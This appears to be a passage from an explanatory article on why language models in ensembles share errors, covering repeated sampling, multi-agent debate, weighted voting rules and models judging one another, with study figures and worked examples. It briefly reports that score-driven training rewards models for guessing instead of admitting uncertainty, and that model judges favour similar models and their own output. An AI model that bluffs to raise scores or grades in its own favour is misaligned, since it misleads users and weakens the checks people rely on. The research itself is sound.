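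Similar post-training could add to the overlap in models' errors by making them answer when they don't know. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty, and developers who train for high scores encourage guessing. In an ensemble, this turns abstentions into wrong votes. The argument doesn't show how often different models make the same guess.

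The available experiments provide little evidence about how much post-training contributes. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data for three of their base models, the gap between copies of one run and separate runs stayed at about 0.18, so the effect of a shared base model doesn't depend on one particular set of safety data. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the models' remaining similarity came from having the same safety training. Itzhak and colleagues swapped instruction data between base models and found that it had a smaller effect than the base model did, but they measured cognitive biases rather than wrong answers to factual questions.

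## Does it help to ask one model many times, or to let models confer?

Neither asking one model the same question many times nor letting several models read and criticise each other's answers removed much of the error that persists when a question is repeated. Researchers have tested both methods, mostly on small open models. The first is inexpensive, and the second seems closer to how people correct mistakes.

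### More answers from one model

Self-consistency, a vote among several answers from one model, can help only if the answers differ. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes an early success in which voting among 40 answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

The guide adds that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, with smaller gains after about 40. On a single question, more samples raise accuracy only if the right answer is the model's most common answer. If a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong 80% of the time, a majority of 25 answers has less than a 0.1% chance of being right. About 20 of the 25 votes will be for the wrong answer, which makes it look well supported.

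Bahuguna measured how often this happens on the 198 multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond. Two small models answered every question at least 64 times:

| Votes | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| 32 | 36.2% | 30.3% |
| 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |

Doubling the number of votes from 32 to 64 added a point or less to accuracy. A vote of 64 was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly because the largest gains, of up to 70 percentage points on one question, outweighed the more frequent losses. Models that are right only about a third of the time will, on many questions, give a particular wrong answer more often than the right one, so voting should reduce accuracy on fewer questions for stronger models.

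Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, took eight samples per question from open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On the mathematics test MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. On four other tests, it closed 16% of the gap for models that reason at length before answering and 9% for the others. When a model was right on most of its samples, the vote almost never made the answer wrong.

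On yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense and future events, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no consistent gain from asking each model 25 times. On questions about future events, every voting method they tried did about as well as chance.

### Two and a half million estimates

Scoring answers as right or wrong shows whether a vote fails, but not how far off its members were. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the size of the errors with Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the participants at a conference drank. They collected 2.51 million estimates from 15 open models on 529 problems, about 350 from each model on each problem. The models worked in teams of 2 to 30 copies, which did not communicate at this stage.

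Fortuna and Bertalanič count errors in orders of magnitude. An estimate of one million for a true value of 10,000 has an error of +2. For any one model, they write the error of answer k on problem j as

e_jk = μ + c_j + u_jk.

Here μ is the model's average error over all problems, and c_j is how far its average error on problem j departs from μ. The residual, u_jk, changes with every answer. If A is the variance of c_j between problems and B is the average variance of the residual, the mean of N independent answers has an expected squared error of

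μ² + A + B/N.

More answers shrink only the last term. For the median model, A made up 90.6% of A + B, so thirty answers are worth 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.10 independent ones by the formula for the effective number of votes.

Teams of thirty reduced the average absolute error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. (Errors were capped at five orders of magnitude.) For comparison, Fortuna and Bertalanič randomized the direction of each error in answers from the same model to the same problem, making it equally likely to be too high or too low. Teams of thirty such answers would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

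The copies fell short of this because their answers were independent draws from a distribution centred on the wrong number. Mutual influence was not the cause, since the errors of two copies on the same team were almost uncorrelated once the average error on each problem was removed.

Part of the persistent error is that all 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, with the changeover typically at about two million. But this pattern explains only about 17% of the variance A, so most of the error was specific to the problem.

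### How the error divides

The same data give a rough size for each of the three parts of error. Two answers from the same model had errors that correlated at 0.906 across problems, while answers from different models correlated at 0.591. Assume that all models have errors of equal variance, divided in the same proportions, and that the three parts are uncorrelated with one another. Answers from different models then have only the shared error in common, while answers from one model also have its model-specific error in common:

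| Part of the error | Calculation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.591 | 59% |
| Model-specific | 0.906 − 0.591 | 32% |
| Random | 1 − 0.906 | 9% |

Repeated sampling reduces only the last 9%. Mixing models can also reduce the 32%.

The assumption of equal variances is only roughly true. The standard deviation of the item-level error ranged from 2.2 orders of magnitude for the most consistent model to 3.1 for the least consistent. However, a separate calculation supports the result. If the shares are right, two models' average errors on each problem should correlate at 0.591 / 0.906 = 0.65. The actual correlation was 0.64 to 0.67, depending on how Fortuna and Bertalanič limited the influence of extreme problems.

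The 59% also includes any mistakes in the answer key. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 of the 529 problems as suspect, but removing them lowered the models' typical shared error by only 5.3%. The shares also leave out μ, because a constant error does not vary between problems. All 15 models overestimated on average, so mixing them would not remove that bias.

### Making the answers differ

Raising the temperature makes nearly identical answers more varied, but in two studies it had little effect on the combined result. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.4 to 1.0 for four of the models, the typical spread within a team of ten grew from 0.10 to 0.44 orders of magnitude, but the team's error changed by about 1% at most. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised it from 0.7 to 1.0 on yes-or-no questions, and the most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases.

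Other changes had mixed results. Teams of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams that each used only one of those models, but did not beat the best of the five. Giving each member a different method of estimation reduced error by 4.6%, but after allowing for the number of prompts tested, this could have been chance. Asking models to list the factors and leave the multiplication to a calculator made the estimates much worse, because the models chose the wrong factors.

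Repetition can help more when a model's answers scatter widely. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, the correlation between gpt-oss-20b's own answers was only 0.19. Thirty answers were equivalent to about 4.5 independent ones, and combining them gave an error 21.7% lower than a single answer's. For the median model on those questions, the reduction was only 2.1%.

These figures may not apply to the strongest current models. Eleven of the 15 models had fewer than 15 billion parameters, the largest had about 73 billion, and all the tasks required numerical estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič also switched off the models' thinking modes, in which a model reasons at length before it answers.

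Althoubi switched thinking on and off in two Qwen3 models. On average across five tests, the share of questions on which fewer than half of the eight samples were right fell from 36.9% with thinking off to 13.6% with it on. But the remaining wrong answers were more alike, so they were less likely to split the vote. On MATH-500, two wrong answers from the larger model matched 49% of the time with thinking on and 30% with it off. Neither study shows how much thinking would reduce the item-level error in numerical estimates.

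### What happened when the copies conferred

In a debate, each model first answers alone, then reads the others' answers and revises its own, usually for two or more rounds. A vote or an average then determines the final answer. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, two rounds of revision reduced the spread of answers in teams of five copies of the same model by 93%. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies ended with the same number on at least half of the problems.

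Debate hardly changed the item-level error. Its standard deviation was 2.64 orders of magnitude both before and after the debate, and the median change in its variance was −0.9%. The average error was 2.281 for a single answer, 2.251 for the average of five and 2.233 after the debate, a total reduction of 2.1% for fifteen times as many generated answers. Debate improved the results of eight models and worsened those of four.

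Even this small gain may not come from sharing answers. In a second set of runs, copies that revised their answers alone improved at least as much as copies that saw their teammates' answers. The spread of answers grew when copies revised alone and shrank by 78% when they saw their teammates' answers, despite instructions not to aim for consensus.

In 22.5% of the single-model teams, a software fault gave at least one copy an incorrect version of a teammate's number. Leaving those teams out did not change the results. The fault also affected about a third of the mixed-model teams, so Fortuna and Bertalanič draw no conclusion about debate between different models.

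### The vote inside a debate

Early reports that debate raises accuracy often compared it with a single answer. But a debate among five models also includes a vote of five, which might produce the gain without any discussion. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two by counting the votes before the debate began. They used five copies of a model and seven tests, ranging from arithmetic to professional medicine. This table gives the average accuracy, using the best of nine debate designs for each model:

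| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote before any debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate beat a single answer, but voting alone did better than debate. For Qwen, the vote's lead depends entirely on arithmetic, where it scored 99% and the debate method with the best overall average scored 76%. The two were almost level on the other six tests. Llama's vote led by more than two points even when arithmetic was excluded.

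Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect little from debate. In their model, each member keeps a count for every possible answer and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its count. After each round, it adds one to an answer's count each time it sees that answer. Suppose a member has a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It then sees five answers from members with the same belief. On average three will be right, which gives (6 + 3) / (10 + 5), again 60%. A single round can raise or lower the belief, but the expected value stays the same, which makes the belief a martingale.

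Discussion can make the final vote less accurate by removing the members' independence, even if no member becomes less accurate on average. If five independent members are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. If they all copy one member chosen at random, that falls to 60%.

The proof assumes that members count answers without judging the arguments for them, and that each member's belief matches the average belief of those it hears from. Real models need not meet these assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the proof with a theory by Hu and colleagues, which gives conditions under which debate beats voting. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that beliefs drift towards the right answer if members give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be right. *Learning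 from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a similar result for models trained to criticise answers accurately.

Choi and colleagues agree that debate could gain a great deal from such a bias. When they used the answer key to stop members from abandoning right answers, Qwen's average accuracy after a five-round debate rose from about 71% to 83%. Without the key, having members keep or copy the majority answer raised it to about 76%, no better than the original vote.

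### The case for debate

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence against the assumption that models respond only to how many others support an answer. The researchers gave two models arguments with every stated answer removed. On both tests, a correct argument moved both models towards the right answer more than an incorrect argument of the same length did.

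They also divide the effect of a debate into gains and losses compared with the initial vote:

gain = H × R + M × I − V × L.

H is the share of questions that the vote gets wrong even though some member has the right answer, and R is the fraction of those that the debate corrects. M is the share on which no member starts with the right answer, and I is the fraction of those that the debate gets right. V is the share that the vote gets right, and L is the fraction of those that the debate changes to a wrong answer.

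For example, suppose the vote is right on 75% of questions, only a minority of models is right on 10%, and no model is right on 15%. If debate corrects the vote on 40% of the questions where a minority was right and 2% of those where no model was, but makes it wrong on 3% of the questions it had right, accuracy rises by 4 + 0.3 − 2.25, or about 2 percentage points. If that 3% is 6% instead, the gain disappears. Shared error makes H small because fewer models start the debate with the right answer.

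Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary debate among four copies of one model beat a vote of 20 samples that used a similar amount of computing. Averaged over eight sets of questions, debate scored 74.8% and the vote 71.6% with Qwen3-4B, while with OLMo3-7B they scored 60.1% and 58.2%. Much of debate's lead with Qwen came from one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8.

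Debates did better when the members had complementary strengths. Zhao and colleagues made slightly altered copies of each model and chose four that together covered more questions, which raised the averages to 77.0% and 62.6%. A vote among altered copies had reached 75.5% and 60.7%, so debate accounts for only part of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues say their results do not show that debate is generally better than voting.

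Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, also report results in favour of conferring. They compared accuracy with the amount of computation used in more than 100 evaluations. Accuracy stopped improving earlier with self-consistency than with methods in which models read each other's answers, particularly on harder tasks.

### Debate and voting at equal cost

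Most other comparisons favour voting over debate when both methods have similar resources. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models in debates with three members and three rounds. Debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points on three of the tests, but did no better than a vote among nine independent answers. Nearly all of its benefit came from the first exchange. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of Qwen2.5-7B that revised their own answers in isolation scored 66.7% on hard general-knowledge questions, against 60.7% for debate. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that debate was always less accurate than a vote on the initial answers on a test of common sense.

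Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, collected 474 comparisons from eight studies that compared debate and similar methods with repeated sampling or with another method on an equal budget. Conferring did no better in 74% of them and trailed by 4.2 points on average. In a ninth study, by Wunderlich and colleagues, conferring was ahead by 2 points. Six of the nine studies set out to check claims about such methods sceptically, so the figures don't show how often debate helps in general.

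Models have more reason to confer when they start with different information, since a vote cannot combine clues that are spread among them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every copy saw the same four clues, which pointed to a wrong option, and two of six further clues, which pointed to the right one. A single copy that saw all the clues was right 92.5% of the time. Debate among the five copies was right 18.2% of the time, which was better than a vote without discussion (7.7%) but worse than guessing among the four options. Every copy mentioned both of its further clues on only 6% of the questions.

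When all five copies saw the same general-knowledge questions, debate scored 56.7% and the vote at the closest available budget scored 58.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The methods differed much more in how often all five copies agreed on a wrong answer, which happened on 16.4% of the questions after debate and 2.4% when the copies answered independently.

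## Can a better way of counting the votes recover the truth?

Instead of using debate to change the votes, developers can count the same votes differently, for example by giving accurate models more weight or by treating closely related models as one. In several tests such rules beat an equal vote, usually by a few percentage points. But each rule relies on an assumption about how the models err, and shared errors can make that assumption false.

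A small example shows how the voting rule can affect accuracy. Five models answer yes-or-no questions. Three are copies that always give the same answer, which is right 75% of the time. The other two are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent of each other and of the copies' errors. In an equal vote, the copies always outvote the other two, so the ensemble is right 75% of the time. Counting the copies as one voter would raise this to 88%, because the other two models would decide the answer when they agreed, and the copies would break the tie when they didn't.

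### Weights for accuracy

If the models' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed, there is an exact best weight for each vote. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that with K possible answers, a model with accuracy x should have the weight

w = ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x)).

With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one that is right 80% of the time gets 1.39, and one that guesses gets zero. The 90% model therefore outvotes two models that are right 60% of the time (0.41 each) but not two that are right 80% of the time. If all the models are equally accurate, an equal vote is the best rule.

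These weights don't improve the five-model ensemble's score. Each weight is correct for its own model, but the rule counts the three copies' shared answer three times. At 1.10 each, the copies have a total weight of 3.30, which exceeds the other two models' 2.77, so the copies' answer always wins and the score stays at 75%.

Even when models make independent errors, weighting their votes can improve only slightly on the best model. Ai and colleagues simulated four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions. An equal vote scored 85.1%, the best model 90.3%, and a vote with ideal weights 91.4%.

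Someone has to grade a sample of answers to find out how accurate each model is. With enough graded answers, a developer can drop the independence assumption. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes a rule for which the developer records how often each answer was right for every pattern of yes and no votes. For the five-model ensemble, this record would show that when the two independent models both vote against the copies, they are right 84% of the time. The drawback is that the number of patterns grows quickly, from 32 for five models to 8,192 for thirteen. Developers can also use graded answers to correct the scores of a panel of judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that correcting the whole panel usually worked better than dropping its least accurate members.

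### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They were thinking of patient records, in which several observers may record the same fact differently.

The method works because independent models agree only when both happen to be right or both happen to be wrong. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions models A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If errors are independent, each of these numbers is the product of the two models' values of 2x − 1, where x is accuracy. For model A, (2x − 1)² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would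 fit the data equally well, so the method must also assume that the models are better than chance.

Dawid and Skene's full procedure handles any number of labels and observers:

1. Take provisional answers, for example from a majority vote.
2. For each model, estimate how often it gives each label when the provisional answer is k.
3. Recalculate the probability that k is right on each item, by multiplying the overall frequency of k by each model's probability of voting as it did.
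4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The procedure estimates a separate error rate for each label, so it can account for a model that overuses one label. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it when models have different patterns of error.

In the five-model ensemble, the procedure fails immediately. The provisional answers are the copies' answers, so the second step rates the copies as 100% accurate and the other two models as 65% accurate. Repeating the steps changes nothing, so the score remains 75%, even though the procedure now marks every answer as certain.

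Human labels can give the procedure better starting values. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to set these values for two language models. With only two models, the procedure needs some outside information, because the rate at which they agree isn't enough to determine the accuracy of each.

Ai and colleagues provide evidence that estimates without labels can still be useful. They inferred each model's accuracy from how often the models agreed, then applied the weights in the formula above. In 48 comparisons, covering 16 ensembles of four models and three tests, the result beat an equal vote 47 times. The table shows the results for the strongest model from each of four families:

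| Test | Equal vote | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two chatbot answers | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| School and university subjects (MMLU) | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Predicting who will leave a maternal-health phone programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

They also looked separately at the MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. An equal vote got 17.2% of these right, and a vote using the estimated weights got 24.8%. An equal vote can get such a question right only if the other two models are both right and a coin toss breaks the tie in their favour. The weights therefore probably helped mainly by breaking ties better, which doesn't help when three or four models share the mistake.

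### Weights for confidence

A voting rule can also give more weight to answers with higher stated confidence. This assumes that models are more confident when they are right. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) warns that without a correction, overconfident models dominate such a vote. The usual correction requires graded answers.

Perfectly calibrated confidence would not be enough either. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, prove this with two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In their model, each voter has a private clue that points to yes or no. The voters know how often clues point to yes if the answer is yes, and how often they do if it is no. From this they calculate how confident to be and how many others will vote yes:

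| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of yes before any clue | 58% | 33% |
| Clues that point to yes if the answer is yes | 95% | 67% |
| Clues that point to yes if the answer is no | 67% | 17% |
| Actual share of yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

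The votes and confidences are identical for the two questions, so any rule that uses only those must get one question wrong. But the voters' predictions of the vote result differ, and Prelec and colleagues built a rule that uses them.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Under their rule, each voter answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The rule then picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. "Yes" gets fewer votes than predicted for Philadelphia and more than predicted for Columbia, so the rule picks the correct answer to both questions.

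A simpler example shows how this can pick the right answer even when most voters are wrong. Suppose that 80% of voters believe that Philadelphia is the capital and expect 95% of people to agree. The other 20% know that it isn't, but expect 80% of people to think it is. The average predicted vote for "yes, it is the capital" is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%, which leaves 8% for "no". "No" wins because it actually gets 20%, more than predicted, while "yes" gets only 80%.

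To correct a wrong majority, the rule needs a minority that knows the answer and foresees the majority's mistake. Suppose the votes are the same but people underestimate how common the mistake is, with yes voters predicting that 75% will vote yes and no voters predicting 60%. The average prediction is then 72%, and because the actual yes vote is higher, at 80%, the rule picks yes, the wrong answer. The rule can also overturn a correct majority if voters expect more agreement than there is.

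The rule has worked well with human voters. Prelec and colleagues tested it on 490 items, including state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, and found that it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge.

For language models, Ai and colleagues replaced the stated predictions with the models' record of agreement, using each model's answer to predict the others'. On yes-or-no questions, their version of the surprisingly popular rule gives each model's vote a weight of 1 − c, where c is the model's average agreement with the other models, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The rule therefore gives less weight to votes that can be predicted from the other models' answers. In the five-model ensemble, each copy gets 0.35 and each of the two independent models gets 0.685. The independent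 models now win whenever they agree, and the score rises to 88%.

The same discount does harm when models agree because they are right. Ai and colleagues give an example with two models that are always right and two that guess. The reliable models always agree with each other, so each gets a weight of 2/3, while each guesser gets a weight of 1. When both guessers pick the wrong answer, they outvote the reliable models. The rule is right 75% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an equal vote that breaks ties at random.

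Ai and colleagues therefore propose the opposite rule, which on yes-or-no questions gives each vote a weight of 1 + c. It is always right in their example, but scores only 75% in the five-model ensemble, where it gives the copies more weight. High agreement can be a sign of accuracy or of duplication. This rule treats it as a sign of accuracy, while the earlier rule treats it as a sign of duplication.

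### Five rules on four tests

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested stated confidence and predicted popularity on five open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 25 times. There were 100 questions each on facts, common sense and future events, and 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-235B, under five rules:

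| | Expert questions | Facts | Common sense | Future events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 21.4% | 69.9% | 75.6% | 51.8% |
| Majority vote | 20.2% | 69.9% | 77.1% | 52.1% |
| Most confident answer | 14.6% | 68.7% | 72.9% | 55.2% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 14.6% | 71.2% | 72.2% | 53.8% |
| Votes weighted by predicted popularity | 22.8% | 66.9% | 69.0% | 48.9% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | 25.4% | 72.1% | 75.3% | 52.0% |

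No rule was consistently better than a single answer, even when all five models were pooled to give 125 votes per question. The models predicted how others would vote much better than they judged whether an answer was right, and their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy.

The tests were too small to rule out gains as modest as those Ai and colleagues found. With 100 questions, most of the 95% confidence intervals extend eight to ten points either way.

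On common-sense questions, GPT-OSS-120B was right in 65.0% of single answers but only 41.2% of majority votes, a drop that is hard to explain by voting alone. Even if the model was always right on the questions that the vote got right, it would have to be right about 40% of the time on the questions that the vote got wrong. Differences in how the study scored single answers and majority votes may have contributed.

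Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested a reversed surprisingly popular rule, which chooses the answer the original rule rejects and differs from the 1 + c weighting. The reversed rule got 28 of the 35 expert questions right (80%), but did no better than chance on the other tests. It did well on the expert questions because the models did much worse than chance, with single answers right only 10% to 28% of the time when a coin toss would score 50%. Reversing every answer from GPT-OSS-20B would have scored about 90%. But nobody can know when to reverse a rule without knowing some of the right answers, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues use the reversal only to show that the rule's signal can point toward or away from the right answer.

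### One vote per family

If developers know which models are related, they can discount duplicates. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested this with 17 models that answer questions about images. The models came from eight families, and five belonged to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL family. Family voting combines the answers within each family into one, then counts that answer as a single vote weighted by the family's accuracy. In the five-model ensemble, this would give the copies one vote and raise the score to 88%.

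Bugaud sorted the 20,001 questions of the VQAv2 test by which models got them right. One class, with 2.5% of the questions, contains only those that the best model got right and an accuracy-weighted vote of all 17 models got wrong. The vote therefore scored 0% on this class, while the best model scored 79% rather than 100% because the test gives partial credit. Family voting scored 26%, which shows that discounting related models can recover some right answers that an ordinary vote loses.

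It also got some questions wrong that the ordinary vote had got right. On the 47.7% of questions where the best model and the vote were both right but some models answered differently, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 90.2%. This cancelled the gain, and overall accuracy fell from 86.70% to 86.57%. On TextVQA, which requires models to read text in images, family voting lost 0.6 points because it reduced the influence of the Qwen2.5-VL models, which were unusually good at reading.

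Bugaud got better results with a gentler correction that divided each model's weight by the size of its family raised to the power 0.4. This roughly halved the weight of each Qwen2.5-VL model. The method also gave more influence to families with a strong member, and it beat the accuracy-weighted vote on all three tests by 0.17 to 0.31 points. A small classifier, trained on graded answers to recognize when to trust a minority, gained more: 0.68 points on VQAv2, 0.61 on TextVQA and 2.45 on GQA, a test of reasoning about images. On GQA it scored 66.5%, compared with 64.3% for the best single model. The simpler family rules also need graded answers to set their weights.

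### Ising models

Family labels are only a rough guide to which models make the same mistakes. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate the links between judges from the votes themselves. They use a formula that physicists developed for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. If the right answer is y, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

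exp(Σ hⱼvⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖvⱼvₖ).

Each vote v is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The value hⱼ reflects how readily judge j votes yes, and Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to vote yes together. The second sum runs over all pairs of judges. A procedure similar to the one by Dawid and Skene estimates h and W from votes without an answer key.

If the links between judges are the same whichever answer is right, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for duplication. If the links depend on the right answer, whether judges agree is itself evidence. Suppose three judges decide whether comments are toxic, and half of the comments are toxic. Judge A is right 60% of the time. Judges B and C each say "toxic" half the time whether or not the comment is toxic, but they agree on 90% of harmless comments and only 20% of toxic ones. If A votes "harmless" and the other two vote "toxic", the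 majority says "toxic". But the probability of these votes is 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 if the comment is harmless and 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 if it is toxic, so the comment has an 87% chance of being harmless.

In an expanded test for the ICML 2026 conference, Balasubramanian and colleagues compared their rules with a weighted vote that assumes independence. They used about ten judges from four companies:

| Task | Weighted vote | Ising, same links for both answers | Ising, links depend on the answer |
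|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of search results | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity of comments | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Accuracy of summaries | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

Gains of 7 to 10 points are much larger than those from family voting, and they are the best evidence that allowing for dependence can help without an answer key. The method needs many items, because ten judges form 45 pairs and the more flexible version estimates a separate link for each pair under each answer. It also works only if the formula describes the judges reasonably well. The main comparison is with other votes, so it doesn't show whether the best single judge would have done as well.

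The estimated links were usually stronger within a company than between companies. For toxicity, they averaged 0.44 to 0.57 within companies and 0.30 between them. For summaries, however, the links among DeepSeek's models (0.10) were slightly weaker than those between companies (0.11), so a rule that relies on family labels would have discounted the wrong votes.

### When the votes look the same

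A unanimous vote looks the same whether it is right or wrong, and none of these rules changes that. Stated confidences and predictions help only if they differ between the two cases.

Graded answers to other questions don't remove this limit. About 9% of the unanimous answers in Kohli's study were wrong. Grading a sample would reveal that share, but not which of the ungraded answers were wrong, and the best rule based on votes alone would still accept every unanimous answer. An Ising model can return no for a unanimous yes if the correct answer in such cases is usually no, but it would then return no for every unanimous yes, including the correct ones.

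Without any graded answers, even an unlimited record of votes can leave the models' accuracy undetermined. In Ai and colleagues' example, two models always agree because they are always right, and two others guess. If the first two were instead copies of a single guesser, the votes would look the same, because the pair would still always agree with each other and would agree with the others only as often as chance predicts. Following the pair would give the right answer 100% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. Ten graded questions would almost certainly distinguish the two cases, since a guesser gets ten yes-or-no questions right only about once in a thousand attempts.

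## What happens when models grade or check one another?

Besides having models vote, developers use one model to check another. The checking model, or judge, may grade the other model's answers on a test, score them during training, or review its work before anyone relies on it. This works only if the judge detects the other model's mistakes.

A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge. Suppose a model answers that "DEEPSEEK" contains two Ds. A judge that counts one D will object, and someone can look into the disagreement, but if the judge also counts two, it will mark the answer correct and nobody will have a reason to check it again. If a model gets 100 answers wrong and the judge shares 40 of those mistakes, those 40 will pass even if the judge catches the other 60.

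### Scores that flatter weaker models

Shared mistakes also distort test scores, some models' more than others'. Kim and colleagues found that judges inflate the scores of models less accurate than themselves. To see how this can happen, suppose a judge marks 100 multiple-choice answers by comparing them with its own, 80 of which are right.

Suppose a judge model is right on 80 of 100 questions and passes only answers that match its own. A weaker model is right on 60 of those 80 questions and wrong on everything else. On the 20 questions the judge misses, the weaker model gives the judge's wrong answer 12 times, so the judge passes 72 of its answers, 12 more than it should. A stronger model is right on all 80 and on 10 of the judge's 20 misses. The judge marks those 10 right answers wrong, and passes 6 of the other 10 because they match its own wrong answers. The stronger model scores 86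 instead of 90, and its lead over the weaker one shrinks from 30 points to 14.

A judge model generally adds a point for each wrong answer it shares with the model it is grading and removes a point for each right answer it would have missed. Weak models give few right answers that the judge would have missed, so their scores tend to be too high.

Judges also favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues measured resemblance with CAPA, their chance-adjusted measure of agreement, and found that judges gave higher scores to more similar models even after controlling for the models' accuracy. Earlier research had found that judges favour their own output. An evaluator can exclude judges from the model family being tested, as the first-aid evaluation did with Gemini, but this solves only part of the problem because models from different companies can also resemble each other.

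### Nine judges and about two votes

Adding more judges should dilute such biases if the judges don't share them. Kohli used the nine models from seven families as a panel of judges. On the main test, in which they judged how two sentences relate, their errors were so correlated that the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones.

Kohli repeated the experiment on three other sets of 1,000 items:

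| Task | Panel vote | Best single judge | Vote if errors were independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How two sentences relate (main test) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| The same task with other sentences | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| The more plausible of two explanations | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| The better of two chatbot answers | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

Most of the judges on the panel were nearly redundant. On the main test, a group of five was worth an average of 1.96 independent votes, and adding the other four judges raised that by only 0.22. Removing any one of six judges made the vote slightly more accurate. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation between them to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

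Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. The three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.9 independent votes, less than the original nine judges had been worth. The best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

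Better weighting recovered little of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's procedure and weights based on each judge's accuracy, and neither closed more than 11% of the gap to the independent prediction on any test. The largest gain was from 88.7% to 89.5%, on the choice between explanations. On the main test, Dawid and Skene's procedure lowered accuracy to 70.7%. A third method, which chose weights to minimise correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap for chatbot answers but did worse than an equal vote on the explanations. Kohli didn't try the Ising models that gained 7 to 10 points on other tasks, so these results don't rule out larger gains from methods that model the links between judges.

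When all nine judges gave the same label on the main test, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented. A unanimous label was therefore wrong about once in eleven cases. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have been wrong only about once in 5,000.

### How human annotators compare

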